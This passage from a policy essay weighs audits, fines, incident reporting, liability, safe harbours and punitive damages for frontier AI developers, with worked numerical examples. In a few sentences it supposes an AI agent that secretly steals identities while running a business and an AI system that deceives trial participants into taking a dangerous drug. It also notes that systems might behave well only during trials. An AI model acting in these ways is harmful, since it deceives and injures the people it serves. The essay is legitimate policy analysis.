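Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. A developer might also take care only while the auditors are there. Brundage and colleagues propose infrequent deep reviews of slow-changing things such as governance, extra reviews after releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of how models behave in use. A certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade when the facts behind it changed.

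Even a thorough review measures effort only indirectly. A safety case is evidence of effort to the extent that a careful developer can produce a convincing one more easily than a careless developer can. Good writers can narrow that difference. An elaborate safety case can also have a fatal omission, as the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft, did.

### Effort that moves to what auditors measure

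A fine can make a developer less safe without reducing its total effort. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides attention among several tasks and cares only about the total. Any reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others. The paper mentions the worry that teachers whose pay depends on tests of basic skills will neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking.

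In their starkest result, an owner hires a builder to renovate a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether the builder pays attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. The best contract then offers no bonus for finishing on time, even if the owner can measure timeliness perfectly.

A developer might face a similar choice between standard tests and open-ended research into dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Suppose it has 100 safety researchers, 50 on each task, and that protection is proportional to the product of the two numbers because each task is useless without the other. The product is initially 50 × 50, or 2,500. If a fine for poor testing leads the developer to move 40 people from research to tests, the product falls to 90 × 10, or 900, even though every audit result may improve.

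The case for having no fine depends on two assumptions. One is that the developer would do a useful amount of both testing and research anyway. If a company would employ no safety researchers without a fine, the fine cannot divert any of them to testing. The other is that testing and research compete. If running tests makes research easier, for instance by producing data on how models fail, Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula implies a stronger incentive to test. Whether the two compete is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between companies.

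Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest remedies other than weaker incentives. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, then offer strong incentives only to the first. A regulator could imitate this by requiring a separate budget and staff for open-ended safety research, and fining the developer over its tests. An employer can also restrict activities that compete with the unmeasured work. Similarly, a regulator might bar developers from moving safety researchers to product work in the weeks before a release. Auditors would have to verify both arrangements, but checking where people work is easier than judging the quality of their research.

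Tests can also be made harder to game. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own criteria rather than just confirm the company's, and to run tests that the company can neither watch nor influence.

### Wrong standards and rules about management

An auditor can accurately check compliance with the wrong standard. In the running example, a required precaution that costs $200 million a year is worth having only if it cuts the yearly chance of disaster by at least a tenth, from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 5,600.

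A regulator that doubts its own choice of precautions can instead regulate how a company chooses them. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules by the stage of a company's work they address. A technology-based rule would tell a developer which filter to install, and a performance-based rule would limit the harm its product may do. A management-based rule would require the developer to look for hazards, plan how to control them, monitor the results and correct its mistakes. Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules are most justified when harm is hard to measure and companies differ widely or change quickly. These conditions fit AI developers well.

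One example is meat processing. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal most microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture began requiring each company to analyse its own production process, identify the points at which it could control contamination, set a limit at each point and keep records. The company chooses the limits and methods, while inspectors can review its records and take samples.

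Coglianese and Lazer then ask whether a government should enforce planning, implementation, or both. Requiring a company to plan could be enough if it would profit from the improvements it discovered. A Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals works this way, and one survey found that about 80 percent of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Protection against a catastrophe is less likely to pay for itself, since most of the benefit goes to other people. The government would then have to enforce both stages, which Coglianese and Lazer consider the most demanding case and probably the most common.

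Enforcing plans without requiring companies to make them can discourage planning. In one of their examples, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so planning is worth $100,000 to it before counting the cost of planning. If there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a precaution that helps only the public, and the regulator would force the company to spend $2 million on it, the expected value of planning falls to minus $100,000 and the company chooses not to plan. A law that held AI developers to their safety plans, but left them free to have no plan or a vague one, would give them the same incentive to avoid planning.

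The rule-writer also has to decide how much detail to demand. A requirement to take "appropriate" precautions is hard to enforce consistently, but a very detailed one brings back the risk that the regulator chooses the wrong precautions. Inspectors need expertise in either case, because even when management-based regulation leaves the choice of precautions to companies, someone has to recognise a bad plan. Coglianese and Lazer cite a US government review which found that inspectors in meat plants typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate the companies' plans.

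### The auditor's own hidden effort

The regulator cannot easily see how hard an auditor works, so hiring one creates a second moral hazard problem. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) study this problem in a model of "regulatory markets", in which AI companies must hire a government-licensed private regulator. Each private regulator chooses whether to invest in good detection methods. The companies see its choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely.

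In the model, paying a regulator a bounty for every unsafe company it catches fails to reward good work. Companies behave safely when they face a capable regulator, which then earns no bounties and cannot recover its investment. The regulator stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues instead propose "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every private regulator and takes the money back if it later finds unsafe conduct that the regulator missed. In their main numerical case, a regulator with good methods spends 1 unit on them, catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time and is paid 1.2 units, while one with poor methods spends nothing and catches nobody. If companies behave safely only when they face a capable regulator, the capable regulator keeps 0.2 units after its spending, and the poor one loses its payment and ends up with nothing.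 Under the bounty, the capable regulator would be 1 unit worse off than the poor one.

The scheme works less well if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. In the model, a capable regulator then keeps its payment only 36 percent of the time, so it loses about 0.57 by investing. A payment above about 2.8 would make investing worthwhile even then, but would also encourage strict regulation where the risk is low. Bova and colleagues simulate regulators and companies that imitate their more successful peers, and find that vigilant incentives make safe conduct much more common but not universal.

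Someone must also discover what the private regulator missed. If only a disaster could reveal it, the loss needed to deter superficial work would again be very large. Suppose an auditor saves $1 million a year by working superficially, its client responds by making low effort, and a disaster then occurs once in 5,000 years on average. The auditor would be deterred only if it stood to lose $5 billion when a disaster occurred. If the government instead repeated one audit in ten and always recognised superficial work, a loss of $10 million would be enough. Vigilant incentives therefore depend on a government that can do some audits itself.

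Commercial pressure adds to the problem, because an auditor may soften its findings to win next year's contract even if this year's fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues would limit how much of an auditor's revenue comes from one client, impose waiting periods on people who move between auditors and AI companies, and create a body to audit the auditors. They also want alternatives to direct payment by the audited company, and would require them at level 3. One alternative is to pay auditors from a central fund, which researchers have tested on factory audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In the running example, replacing the compliant auditor with the rigorous one would cut the necessary fine by five-sixths.

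### Penalties that discourage reporting

A developer often learns of a dangerous incident before anyone else. If it faces a large fine for reporting the incident and has a good chance of hiding it, it will probably stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell show how to avoid this. Let r be the penalty for a reported incident, s the penalty for one that the authority discovers, and p the chance of discovery. A risk-neutral developer reports if r is no greater than ps.

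Suppose a regulator discovers 20 percent of concealed incidents and fines the developer $500 million for each. Concealing an incident then costs the developer $100 million on average, so it will report the incident if reporting costs no more than that. If the fine for a reported incident is exactly $100 million, this lower fine leaves the developer with the same incentive to prevent incidents as it would have without a reporting scheme. The regulator also saves money because it doesn't have to investigate the incidents that developers report.

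When harms differ in seriousness, the best scheme in the model most often investigates people who report nothing and least often investigates those who confess to the worst acts. For AI, this would mean that a developer with no reported incidents should expect the most audits. In the model, the penalty for concealment should also be as large as possible. But investigators make mistakes, and once everyone who has something to report does so, the only people punished for concealment are those who had nothing to report. Kaplow and Shavell accept that this can justify lower penalties when people dislike risk.

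It is harder to get developers to report near misses, because near misses leave no victims to complain. If a concealed near miss had a 1 percent chance of being discovered and the penalty for concealment were $500 million, the penalty for a reported near miss could be no more than $5 million, or the developer would do better to conceal it. The report could also help victims of other incidents sue, and the developer would count those damages as a cost of reporting. A regulator that wants to hear about near misses may therefore have to charge almost nothing for them or protect the reports from use in court. It could also raise the chance of discovery, for instance by protecting and rewarding whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest both measures for detecting what companies withhold.

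Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done. A developer may not know that its model has misbehaved unless it pays for monitoring, and a penalty on reported incidents gives the developer a reason not to monitor. The regulator would have to require the monitoring separately and audit it.

A count of reported incidents can be a misleading measure of effort. Suppose a careless developer has ten incidents a year and notices two, while a careful one has four and notices three. If both report everything they notice, a fixed fine per report would cost the careful developer 50 percent more than the careless one.

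## Theory of when each penalty works better and when both are needed

Fining the conduct and fining the harm would work equally well if the regulator could see every instance of low effort, and if the developer could pay any fine and cared only about its average loss. In the running example, low effort adds 0.00015 to the yearly chance of disaster. A fine of $200 million for each year of low effort would deter the developer as well as a fine of $1.33 trillion for a disaster, because 0.00015 × $1.33 trillion is about $200 million. In general, if an act adds p to the probability of harm, a fine of f that is certain to follow the act is equivalent to a fine of f/p for the harm.

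The two penalties stop being equivalent when any of these conditions fails. Limited assets favour a fine for low effort, since the developer in the example can pay $200 million a year but not $1.33 trillion. Risk aversion usually favours it too. A risk-averse developer would fear the larger fine more than its average cost suggests, so the government could lower that fine somewhat. But the developer would still have a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of paying it even if it did everything right, and it might give up a worthwhile product to avoid that risk. A careful developer never pays a fine for low effort if the regulator sees effort correctly.

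A fine for harm works better than a fine for an action when the developer can still limit the damage after acting. Suppose a developer releases a model without a required test and then notices that criminals are using it to plan attacks. It owes the fine for skipping the test whatever it does next, but a fine for harm gives it a reason to withdraw the model or warn the likely victims.

Penalties for harm also have an advantage when each punishment is expensive to carry out, as prison is. A careful developer's executives would go to prison once in 20,000 years on average if the penalty were for a disaster, but about once a decade if it were for failing an audit and the auditor wrongly flagged 10 percent of careful developers each year.

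### Four considerations for an AI developer

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

In an example from Shavell, a person cutting down a backyard tree knows far better than any authority how likely it is to hit the neighbour's garage, so it makes sense to leave the precautions to that person and charge for any damage. An authority may know more about environmental and health risks, because judging them can take medical or ecological expertise. An AI developer knows its unreleased models, its training methods and the odd results its staff noticed but never published. This knowledge favours liability. But a government may know more about the weaknesses of a power grid, the plans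 of hostile states or near misses at rival developers.

The developer in the running example could pay for the $100 billion harm but not the $10 trillion disaster, so the same company may need regulation for one risk but not another.

Injurers can escape lawsuits when victims cannot trace the harm to its source, when the harm takes many years to appear, or when each victim loses too little to justify suing. If criminals used a voice-cloning tool to steal $50 from each of ten million people, the total loss would be $500 million, but few victims would find it worthwhile to sue alone. Many victims of a catastrophe would sue, but they might struggle to prove which company's model caused the harm.

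Liability is cheaper to run because courts work only after harm occurs, while inspectors work every year. The difference hardly matters for the few companies that build the most capable models. Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost about $1 million or more. At $1 million each, auditing ten developers would cost $10 million a year, while auditing 10,000 businesses that build on their models would cost $10 billion.

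These points favour liability for harms that a developer can pay for and a court can trace. Liability alone is not enough for the largest disasters, because the developer could not pay for them, but the developer's better knowledge is still a reason not to let the regulator choose every precaution. The list leaves out hidden effort, because Shavell assumes that a regulator can observe the care it requires.

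### A minimum standard with liability on top

In Shavell's model, companies differ in the harm h that an accident would cause. Each company knows its own h, while the regulator knows only how h varies across companies. A company has assets y and faces a lawsuit with probability q after an accident. Under liability, it therefore chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the probability of an accident and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. It spends too little if it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay in full. But more dangerous companies still spend more, at least until the harm exceeds their assets.

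A regulator that cannot tell which companies are more dangerous has to set one standard for all of them. The best single standard is the level of care that would be right for a company posing average harm. It is too strict for safer companies and too lax for more dangerous ones.

In Shavell's example, the harm is equally likely to be any amount from $10,000 to $100,000, in steps of $1,000. With regulation alone, the best standard requires everyone to spend $86.12 on care. If companies are also liable for harm, the best standard depends on their assets and their chance of facing a lawsuit.

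| Assets and chance of a lawsuit | Better instrument if used alone | Best standard alongside liability | Companies that the standard affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 and 90% | Liability | $70 | Those with harm below about $13,000 |
| $70,000 and 65% | Liability | $76 | Those with harm below about $31,000 |
| $60,000 and 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the top two rows, both instruments together work better than either alone. Liability makes most of the riskier companies do more than the minimum, so the regulator can lower its standard and spare the safest companies some needless expense. This works only if a company that meets the standard remains liable, which Shavell describes as the general legal principle. In the bottom row, liability is so weak that no company does more than the standard requires, so adding it to the standard has no effect.

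A very large AI disaster resembles the bottom row. In the earlier example where effort varies by degree, liability leads the developer to spend about $173 million a year instead of the right amount, $500 million. A regulator that could see all the spending would require $500 million, and liability would never lead the developer to spend more than that.

Shavell also considers a case in which only the regulator knows the size of one part of the harm. This part is the same for every company and equally likely to be $0, $10,000 or $20,000. The companies know only these odds, so they act as if it were about $10,000. With assets of $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of a lawsuit, the best standard alongside liability is $70 if this part is $10,000 and $81 if it is $20,000. If it is zero, there should be no standard, because the companies are already more careful than necessary. A minimum standard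 for AI is therefore more valuable if developers underestimate the risk and the regulator knows better.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that the gain from using both instruments in Shavell's model comes from an error that courts could correct by using Bentham's formula to raise the damages for injurers that do face a lawsuit. Schmitz proves that after this correction, if all companies have the same assets, a government should use either liability or regulation but never both. Liability then produces exactly the right care from every company that can pay the corrected damages, so adding a standard could only make some of them spend too much on care. If the government wants more care than the companies' assets can motivate, it has to set a standard higher than the care liability would produce, and liability then has no additional effect.

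Schmitz finds that using both can still help if companies differ in wealth, because the standard governs the poor ones and liability gives the rich ones a reason to do more than it requires. AI developers differ in this way for medium-sized harms, since a $100 billion accident would bankrupt a small start-up but not Alphabet. If the regulator could set a separate standard for each level of wealth, there would again be no reason to use both on the same company. It would regulate the poor companies and leave the rich ones to liability, although Schmitz notes that such unequal treatment might be unacceptable. No developer could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so his reasoning would probably favour regulation alone in that case.

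### Audits that see only half the effort

Both Shavell and Schmitz assume that an authority can verify care. If the authority can verify only some of the care a developer takes, there is a stronger reason to use both penalties, even with a single developer whose wealth everybody knows.

Suppose the $200 million of high effort in the running example has two halves. The visible half is work that auditors can check, such as standard tests and security controls. It costs $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of disaster by 0.005 percentage points. The hidden half, which includes open-ended research and following up strange results, also costs $100 million a year but cuts the chance by 0.01 percentage points. The developer can choose either half, both or neither.

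With $1.2 trillion to lose, the developer lowers its expected penalty by $120 million a year if it does the hidden half of the safety effort, which is more than that half costs. The visible half lowers the expected penalty by only $60 million a year, which is less than it costs. Under liability alone, the developer therefore does only the hidden half. When it had to choose between all of the effort and none, it chose none, because the low return on the visible half made the full effort not worth its cost.

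Audits alone can get a developer to do only the visible half of the safety work. With the rigorous auditor's flag rates of 70 and 10 percent, a fine of $167 million is enough for that. No fine for failing this audit would get the developer to do the hidden half, because that half doesn't affect the audit's result.

| Penalties | Spending on effort | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm per year | Total expected cost per year |
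|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1 in 5,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Audits alone | $100 million | About 1 in 6,700 | $1.5 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Liability alone | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Both | $200 million | 1 in 20,000 | $500 million | $700 million |

Liability also makes audits cheaper for careful developers. Because liability supplies $60 million of the $100 million needed to motivate the visible half, the fine for failing an audit can fall from $167 million to $67 million. False flags then cost a careful developer about $7 million a year instead of $17 million.

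This result depends on the developer's wealth. A developer will make the hidden half of the safety effort only if it has at least $1 trillion at stake. A developer with $500 billion would gain only $50 million a year from the hidden half, so it would make only the visible effort even under both penalties.

The result also assumes that work on one half does not raise the cost of the other. Suppose that preparing for audits ties up scarce researchers and raises the cost of the hidden half to $130 million. With a $167 million fine for failing an audit, the developer would do the visible half but drop the hidden half, because doing the hidden half would lower its expected penalty by only $120 million. Adding these audits to liability would then raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,700.

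*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) divides the problem in a similar way. In its model, a company first picks a technology for controlling pollution and then decides how carefully to operate it. The company knows more than the regulator about which technology is best, and the regulator can observe how the company operates it only by paying for monitoring. If pollution is easy to measure and the necessary penalty would not bankrupt the company, the regulator needs only a penalty for pollution.

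A penalty limited by the company's wealth may be large enough to make the company choose the right technology but too small to make it operate that technology carefully. If the regulator monitors the operation, it can use the whole penalty to influence the choice of technology. An AI regulator could likewise check that a developer carries out its safety plan and rely on liability to give the developer a reason to choose a good plan. Hueth and Melkonyan assume that the company cannot misrepresent its technology to a regulator that monitors it, but an AI developer might well be able to present a weak plan as a strong one.

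### When passing an audit should protect a developer from lawsuits

Some proposals would give developers that meet a standard a safe harbour, which protects them from some liability. Dean Ball's proposal, for example, would protect developers that obtain a certificate. The economic argument for a safe harbour is that courts make mistakes, and a company that expects to lose lawsuits it should win may abandon a product that would have benefited many people.

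*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) models two types of companies. Unsafe companies should take a costly precaution, and safe ones don't need it. After an accident, a court can see whether the company took the precaution but may misjudge whether it should have. Some safe companies therefore pay undeserved damages, and others stay out of the market for fear of this. Their absence matters because a company's product is worth more to society than the company earns from it. A regulator can help by classifying companies in advance and reducing the damages for those it considers safe.

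How far compliance should reduce damages depends on the regulator's mistakes. The regulator will classify some unsafe companies as safe, and a full safe harbour leaves those companies with no reason to take the precaution. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that full protection is right only if even an unsafe company that takes no precaution does more good than harm. Otherwise, compliance should reduce damages but not eliminate them. They expect few activities to qualify for full protection, and think that some vaccines might but that aircraft maintenance would not. They also find that regulation alone is no better than litigation alone if courts and regulators are equally prone to error, so the case for regulation depends on the regulator's expertise.

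The argument for a full safe harbour requires that a product be worth more to society than the harm caused by low effort, and that fear of lawsuits would otherwise drive it off the market. A popular AI model could easily meet the first condition in the running example, where low effort causes $2 billion of expected harm a year. But under strict liability, a careful developer in the example expects to lose $60 million a year to disasters, and a company with $1.2 trillion in assets is unlikely to abandon a successful product for that. The argument applies better to a small developer, or to one that gives its models away and captures little of their value.

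Schwartzstein and Shleifer also assume that the court can see perfectly whether a company took the precaution. In the split-effort example, a full safe harbour for passing the audit would remove the developer's reason to make the hidden effort. With the visible effort alone, it would pass the audit nine times out of ten, so adding the hidden effort would lower its expected penalty by only $12 million a year. Total expected costs would rise from $700 million to $1.6 billion. Limited protection would be much less harmful. If the government capped damages at $1 trillion instead of $1.2 trillion for a developer that passed the audit, the developer would still make both kinds of effort.

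The same model also implies that regulators should not fine a company before an accident, because the accident is itself evidence that the company was unsafe. This may be good advice when companies can pay, which Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume by setting aside the judgment-proof problem and allowing courts to award damages of any size. But if a disaster would bankrupt the developer, a regulator that waits for it gives up most of the penalty.

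*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion about safe harbours from a model of product testing. A company pays to test a product that may be good or bad, then releases or abandons it. More information arrives after release, and the company may withdraw the product. Without regulation, the company would release it immediately and never withdraw it.

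The best policy in this model depends on how much of a good product's value goes to people other than the company. If little does, the company is too willing to keep testing a doubtful product, because it would collect the profits but not bear the losses. The government should then require approval before release and impose liability. If a lot of the value goes to other people, the company gives up on promising products too soon, so the government should drop liability and make approval easier. In this model, everyone sees the test results, so a company cannot run a test ten times and report only the best result. If developers can do this, approval is less reliable and the argument for dropping liability is weaker.

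### Developers that are more optimistic than society

Even full liability can fail to deter a developer that underestimates the risk. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models this problem.

The model has two periods. In the first, a developer can release its system to everyone or run a trial with a limited number of users. A larger trial is more likely to reveal how much harm the system does to other people, but it also exposes society to more of that harm. In the second period, the developer releases the system to everyone or withdraws it. Without regulation, the developer runs trials that are too large and releases some systems that do more harm than good, because it ignores most of the harm to others.

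Charging the developer for all the damage that occurs solves the problem if the developer and society agree about the risks, but not if the developer is more optimistic. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion, and society expects it to cause $3 billion of damage but the developer expects only $500 million. The developer would go ahead, expecting a $500 million profit after paying for the damage.

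Tripling the charge would stop this release, since the developer would then expect to pay $1.5 billion. But it would also stop a good release, such as another developer's product that would earn $1 billion and that everyone agreed would cause $500 million of damage, because that developer would also expect to pay $1.5 billion. To stop only the bad release, the regulator would have to adjust the charge to each developer's private beliefs, which it cannot see.

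A regulator that charges for expected harm in advance can use its own estimate of the harm, but it still has to correct for the developer's optimism, particularly during the trial. It can't rely on developers to report their beliefs truthfully, because the most optimistic ones would owe the most and so would pretend to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues instead recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or only a trial with a limited number of users. After seeing the trial results, it approves the system or orders its withdrawal. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society and will go as far as the regulator allows. The policy also works when developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause. Charging for actual damage fails in that case,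 even if everyone agrees about the risks.

In the model, the developer's beliefs are hidden, but its effort is not. The developer decides how widely to release a system, which anyone can observe, and makes no separate choice about how much safety work to do. The trial's result is public, the developer cannot falsify it, and a release can be reversed. Approval would be less reliable if a system behaved well only during trials, or if someone could copy it before the regulator ordered its withdrawal. A limited trial would also be very unlikely to include a disaster that happens once in 5,000 years, so it would have to reveal the dangerous capability in some other way.

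The policy also treats society's beliefs as correct. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, two-stage approval will block products that would have done more good than harm. Liability has an advantage here because it lets a developer with better information act on its own judgement at its own financial risk.

The 2026 version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, keeps the main result and adds the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before releasing it more widely. The example makes a trial stage more realistic, but it does not test the claim that unregulated developers choose trials that are too large.

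Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have not always favoured approval over liability. The first version of their paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough. Combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome if testing was cheap, even when developers could not pay for all the harm. The January 2024 revision also found approval or testing insufficient. The three economists have reached different conclusions about whether liability is necessary, which is a good reason not to base a law on any one version of the model.

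### Developers and the businesses that build on their models

A regulator must also decide which company to hold to a standard. For many AI products, one company develops a general model and another adapts it for a use such as medical advice.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how a safety standard that applies only to the company adapting a developer's AI could make the product less safe. In the paper's model, the developer invests in safety first, the adapting company then adds to it, and the two share revenue that rises with the product's safety. If the law requires the adapting company to reach a minimum safety level, the developer can cut its own investment and leave the adapting company to make up the difference.

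In Laufer and colleagues' simplest numerical case, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5 with no regulation. Requiring a minimum of 0.49 from the adapting company lowers the product's safety to 0.49. If the companies split the revenue equally, the developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to zero. They prove that in their basic model, some weak standard lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level does not lower safety.

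Standards for both companies can make the product safer and raise both their profits. In the numerical case, minimum levels of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product do both. Each company would like to invest more if it could rely on the other to do the same, but neither can trust the other's promise. This might explain why some companies ask for regulation.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* reaches a different conclusion about weak standards. In its model, several competing businesses use one developer's system, and a minimum standard for these businesses never reduces the developer's investment. A standard below the level they would reach anyway has no effect. The paper attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler model of safety costs, competition and bargaining. It also finds that the developer may invest too little in safety, because the fees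 it negotiates with each business do not reward it for the full benefit. A minimum standard for the developer itself can correct this, although a very strict one might drive it out of the market.

Both models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its standard perfectly, so neither covers a developer that can hide its neglect. The market model also excludes catastrophic risks, and in its main version the developer pays nothing directly for accidents. The disagreement about weak standards matters less if the regulator sets a separate standard for the developer, because the developer then cannot leave all the safety work to the businesses that use its AI model.

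## Legal and policy arguments about AI developers

In the United States, someone harmed by an AI system can already sue its developer under tort law, which covers most civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The victim usually has to prove negligence, and can recover compensatory damages for the loss. Legal scholars disagree about how much these lawsuits can do to make AI safe.

### Punitive damages for warning shots

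Law professor Gabriel Weil argues that AI governance should rely mainly on tort law (*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, 2024). Weil contrasts AI with climate change. A tax suits carbon emissions better than lawsuits do, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, nobody can say in advance how much risk a developer's decision adds, but victims can often identify the system that harmed them. Liability also gives developers a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of. Weil considers this essential because nobody, including the leading companies, yet knows how to make very capable systems safe.

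Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, prefers strict liability because courts ask narrow questions about negligence. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI developer followed established safety practices, not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. A Rhode Island bill that he helped design addresses one gap that negligence law leaves. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable business and the agent secretly steals people's identities. If the user could not have foreseen the theft, the developer would have to pay, even if nobody could name a precaution it had neglected.

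In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) accepts that strict liability would reduce risk but argues that it could still leave potential victims worse off, if their cost of insuring against injury rose enough to outweigh the gain in safety.

Strict liability also does not help when a developer cannot pay. Weil proposes charging the developer for a possible catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals that it could have happened. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and deceives people into taking a dangerous drug. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add $2 billion in punitive damages (damages beyond the victims' own losses), or $20 million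 per participant.

The $2 billion award is enough only if deploying such a system always leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If only one deployment in ten led to one, the award would have to be $20 billion for the developer to bear the full expected harm. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* implies this kind of correction, because its stated goal is that developers should expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause.

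In the running example, suppose warning shots occur in 10 percent of years under low effort and 4 percent under high effort. High effort costs $200 million a year, so the threshold is $200 million divided by 0.06, or about $3.3 billion. The developer could pay that with less than 0.3 percent of its $1.2 trillion in assets, whereas the threshold for a penalty imposed only after a disaster was $1.33 trillion. If the developer would also lose all its assets in a disaster, that risk would provide $180 million of the $200 million incentive it needs, and a penalty of $333 million for each warning shot would provide the rest.

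Weil would charge more than the threshold, because he wants the developer to bear all the expected harm. Even with high effort, the expected harm is $500 million a year, or $12.5 billion per warning shot. A jury that underestimated this figure by 70 percent would still set a penalty above $3.3 billion, which supports Weil's view that juries do not need to be precise. He also points out that a jury would know more than a regulator did before release, because the jury would have seen how the system failed.

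American law does not currently allow such awards. Courts require malice or recklessness before they impose punitive damages, and are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensatory damages. In the clinical trial, the multiple would be 200. In the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil says he doesn't expect courts to change these rules, and notes that they ignored similar advice from Polinsky and Shavell. He therefore looks to legislatures, which could also announce the rule before the first accident. Developers would then have a reason to take care even if no court ever awarded the damages.

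A developer might respond by suppressing warning shots without reducing the larger risk. Suppose that for $10 million a year it could train its models to avoid just the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits. Warning shots would occur in 4 percent of years instead of 10 percent, but the yearly chance of disaster would stay at 1 in 5,000. High effort would cost $190 million a year more than suppression and save the developer only $180 million a year in expected liability for disasters, so it would choose suppression. A larger penalty for warning shots would not change this choice, because the developer would owe it equally often under suppression and high effort.

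Weil grants this objection and answers that courts should award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest further precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. If a superficial fix would have prevented the accident, the award would be small and the developer would gain little from suppression. But the developer would then have no new reason to exert high effort. A court would also have to determine which precautions were superficial, which is close to the problem of observing safety effort that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

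### Regulation first, with tort law as a supplement

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* by van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), who want both tort law and regulation but would choose regulation if they could have only one. They see several advantages in tort law: it can adapt case by case, an industry has more trouble capturing many courts than one agency, and a careless company may have to pay even if it met every regulation. Their doubts about tort law concern causation, delay and the size of the largest harms.

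Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which developer's AI it was. If the victim finds out, the developer may blame a company that modified the model or the person who misused it. Lawsuits can take years or decades, and most end in settlements that set no precedent, so the law may develop more slowly than the technology. In a catastrophe, the developer's assets limit what victims can collect, and judges sometimes restrict liability for enormous harms because they consider such liability unfair.

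Van der Merwe and colleagues also worry that the threat of a lawsuit might deter cautious companies from releasing a risky model but fail to deter overconfident ones, so that the companies worst at judging risk would deploy the most. Under a negligence rule, a company might avoid investigating a danger because its own records could later help a plaintiff.

Weil replies that legislation can fix much of this. A statute could settle the rules in advance, punitive damages could address the largest risks, and compulsory insurance could bring in a more cautious party when a developer is overconfident. He adds that regulators must estimate the same risks as juries, but earlier and with less information. If a safety rule is clearly worth its cost, he argues, a developer facing liability would probably follow it anyway.

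That last claim fails if the developer cannot pay for the harm. In the split-effort example, the visible half of the effort costs $100 million a year and prevents $500 million of expected harm, but a developer with $1.2 trillion to lose skips it unless it also faces a fine for failing audits. Weil does accept regulation in some areas. For example, he thinks protecting models from foreign intelligence services may require rules and government help, and the release of freely downloadable models may need direct regulation.

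When van der Merwe and colleagues wrote, the United States had almost no regulation of the most capable AI, and they saw tort law partly as a stopgap. Lawmakers have since done more to require disclosure than to extend liability. California's governor vetoed a liability bill in 2024 and a year later signed SB 53, which requires large developers to report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million. In the running example, inducing high effort took a fine of $333 million even with the rigorous auditor. The European Union has also moved away from extending liability, abandoning its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025).

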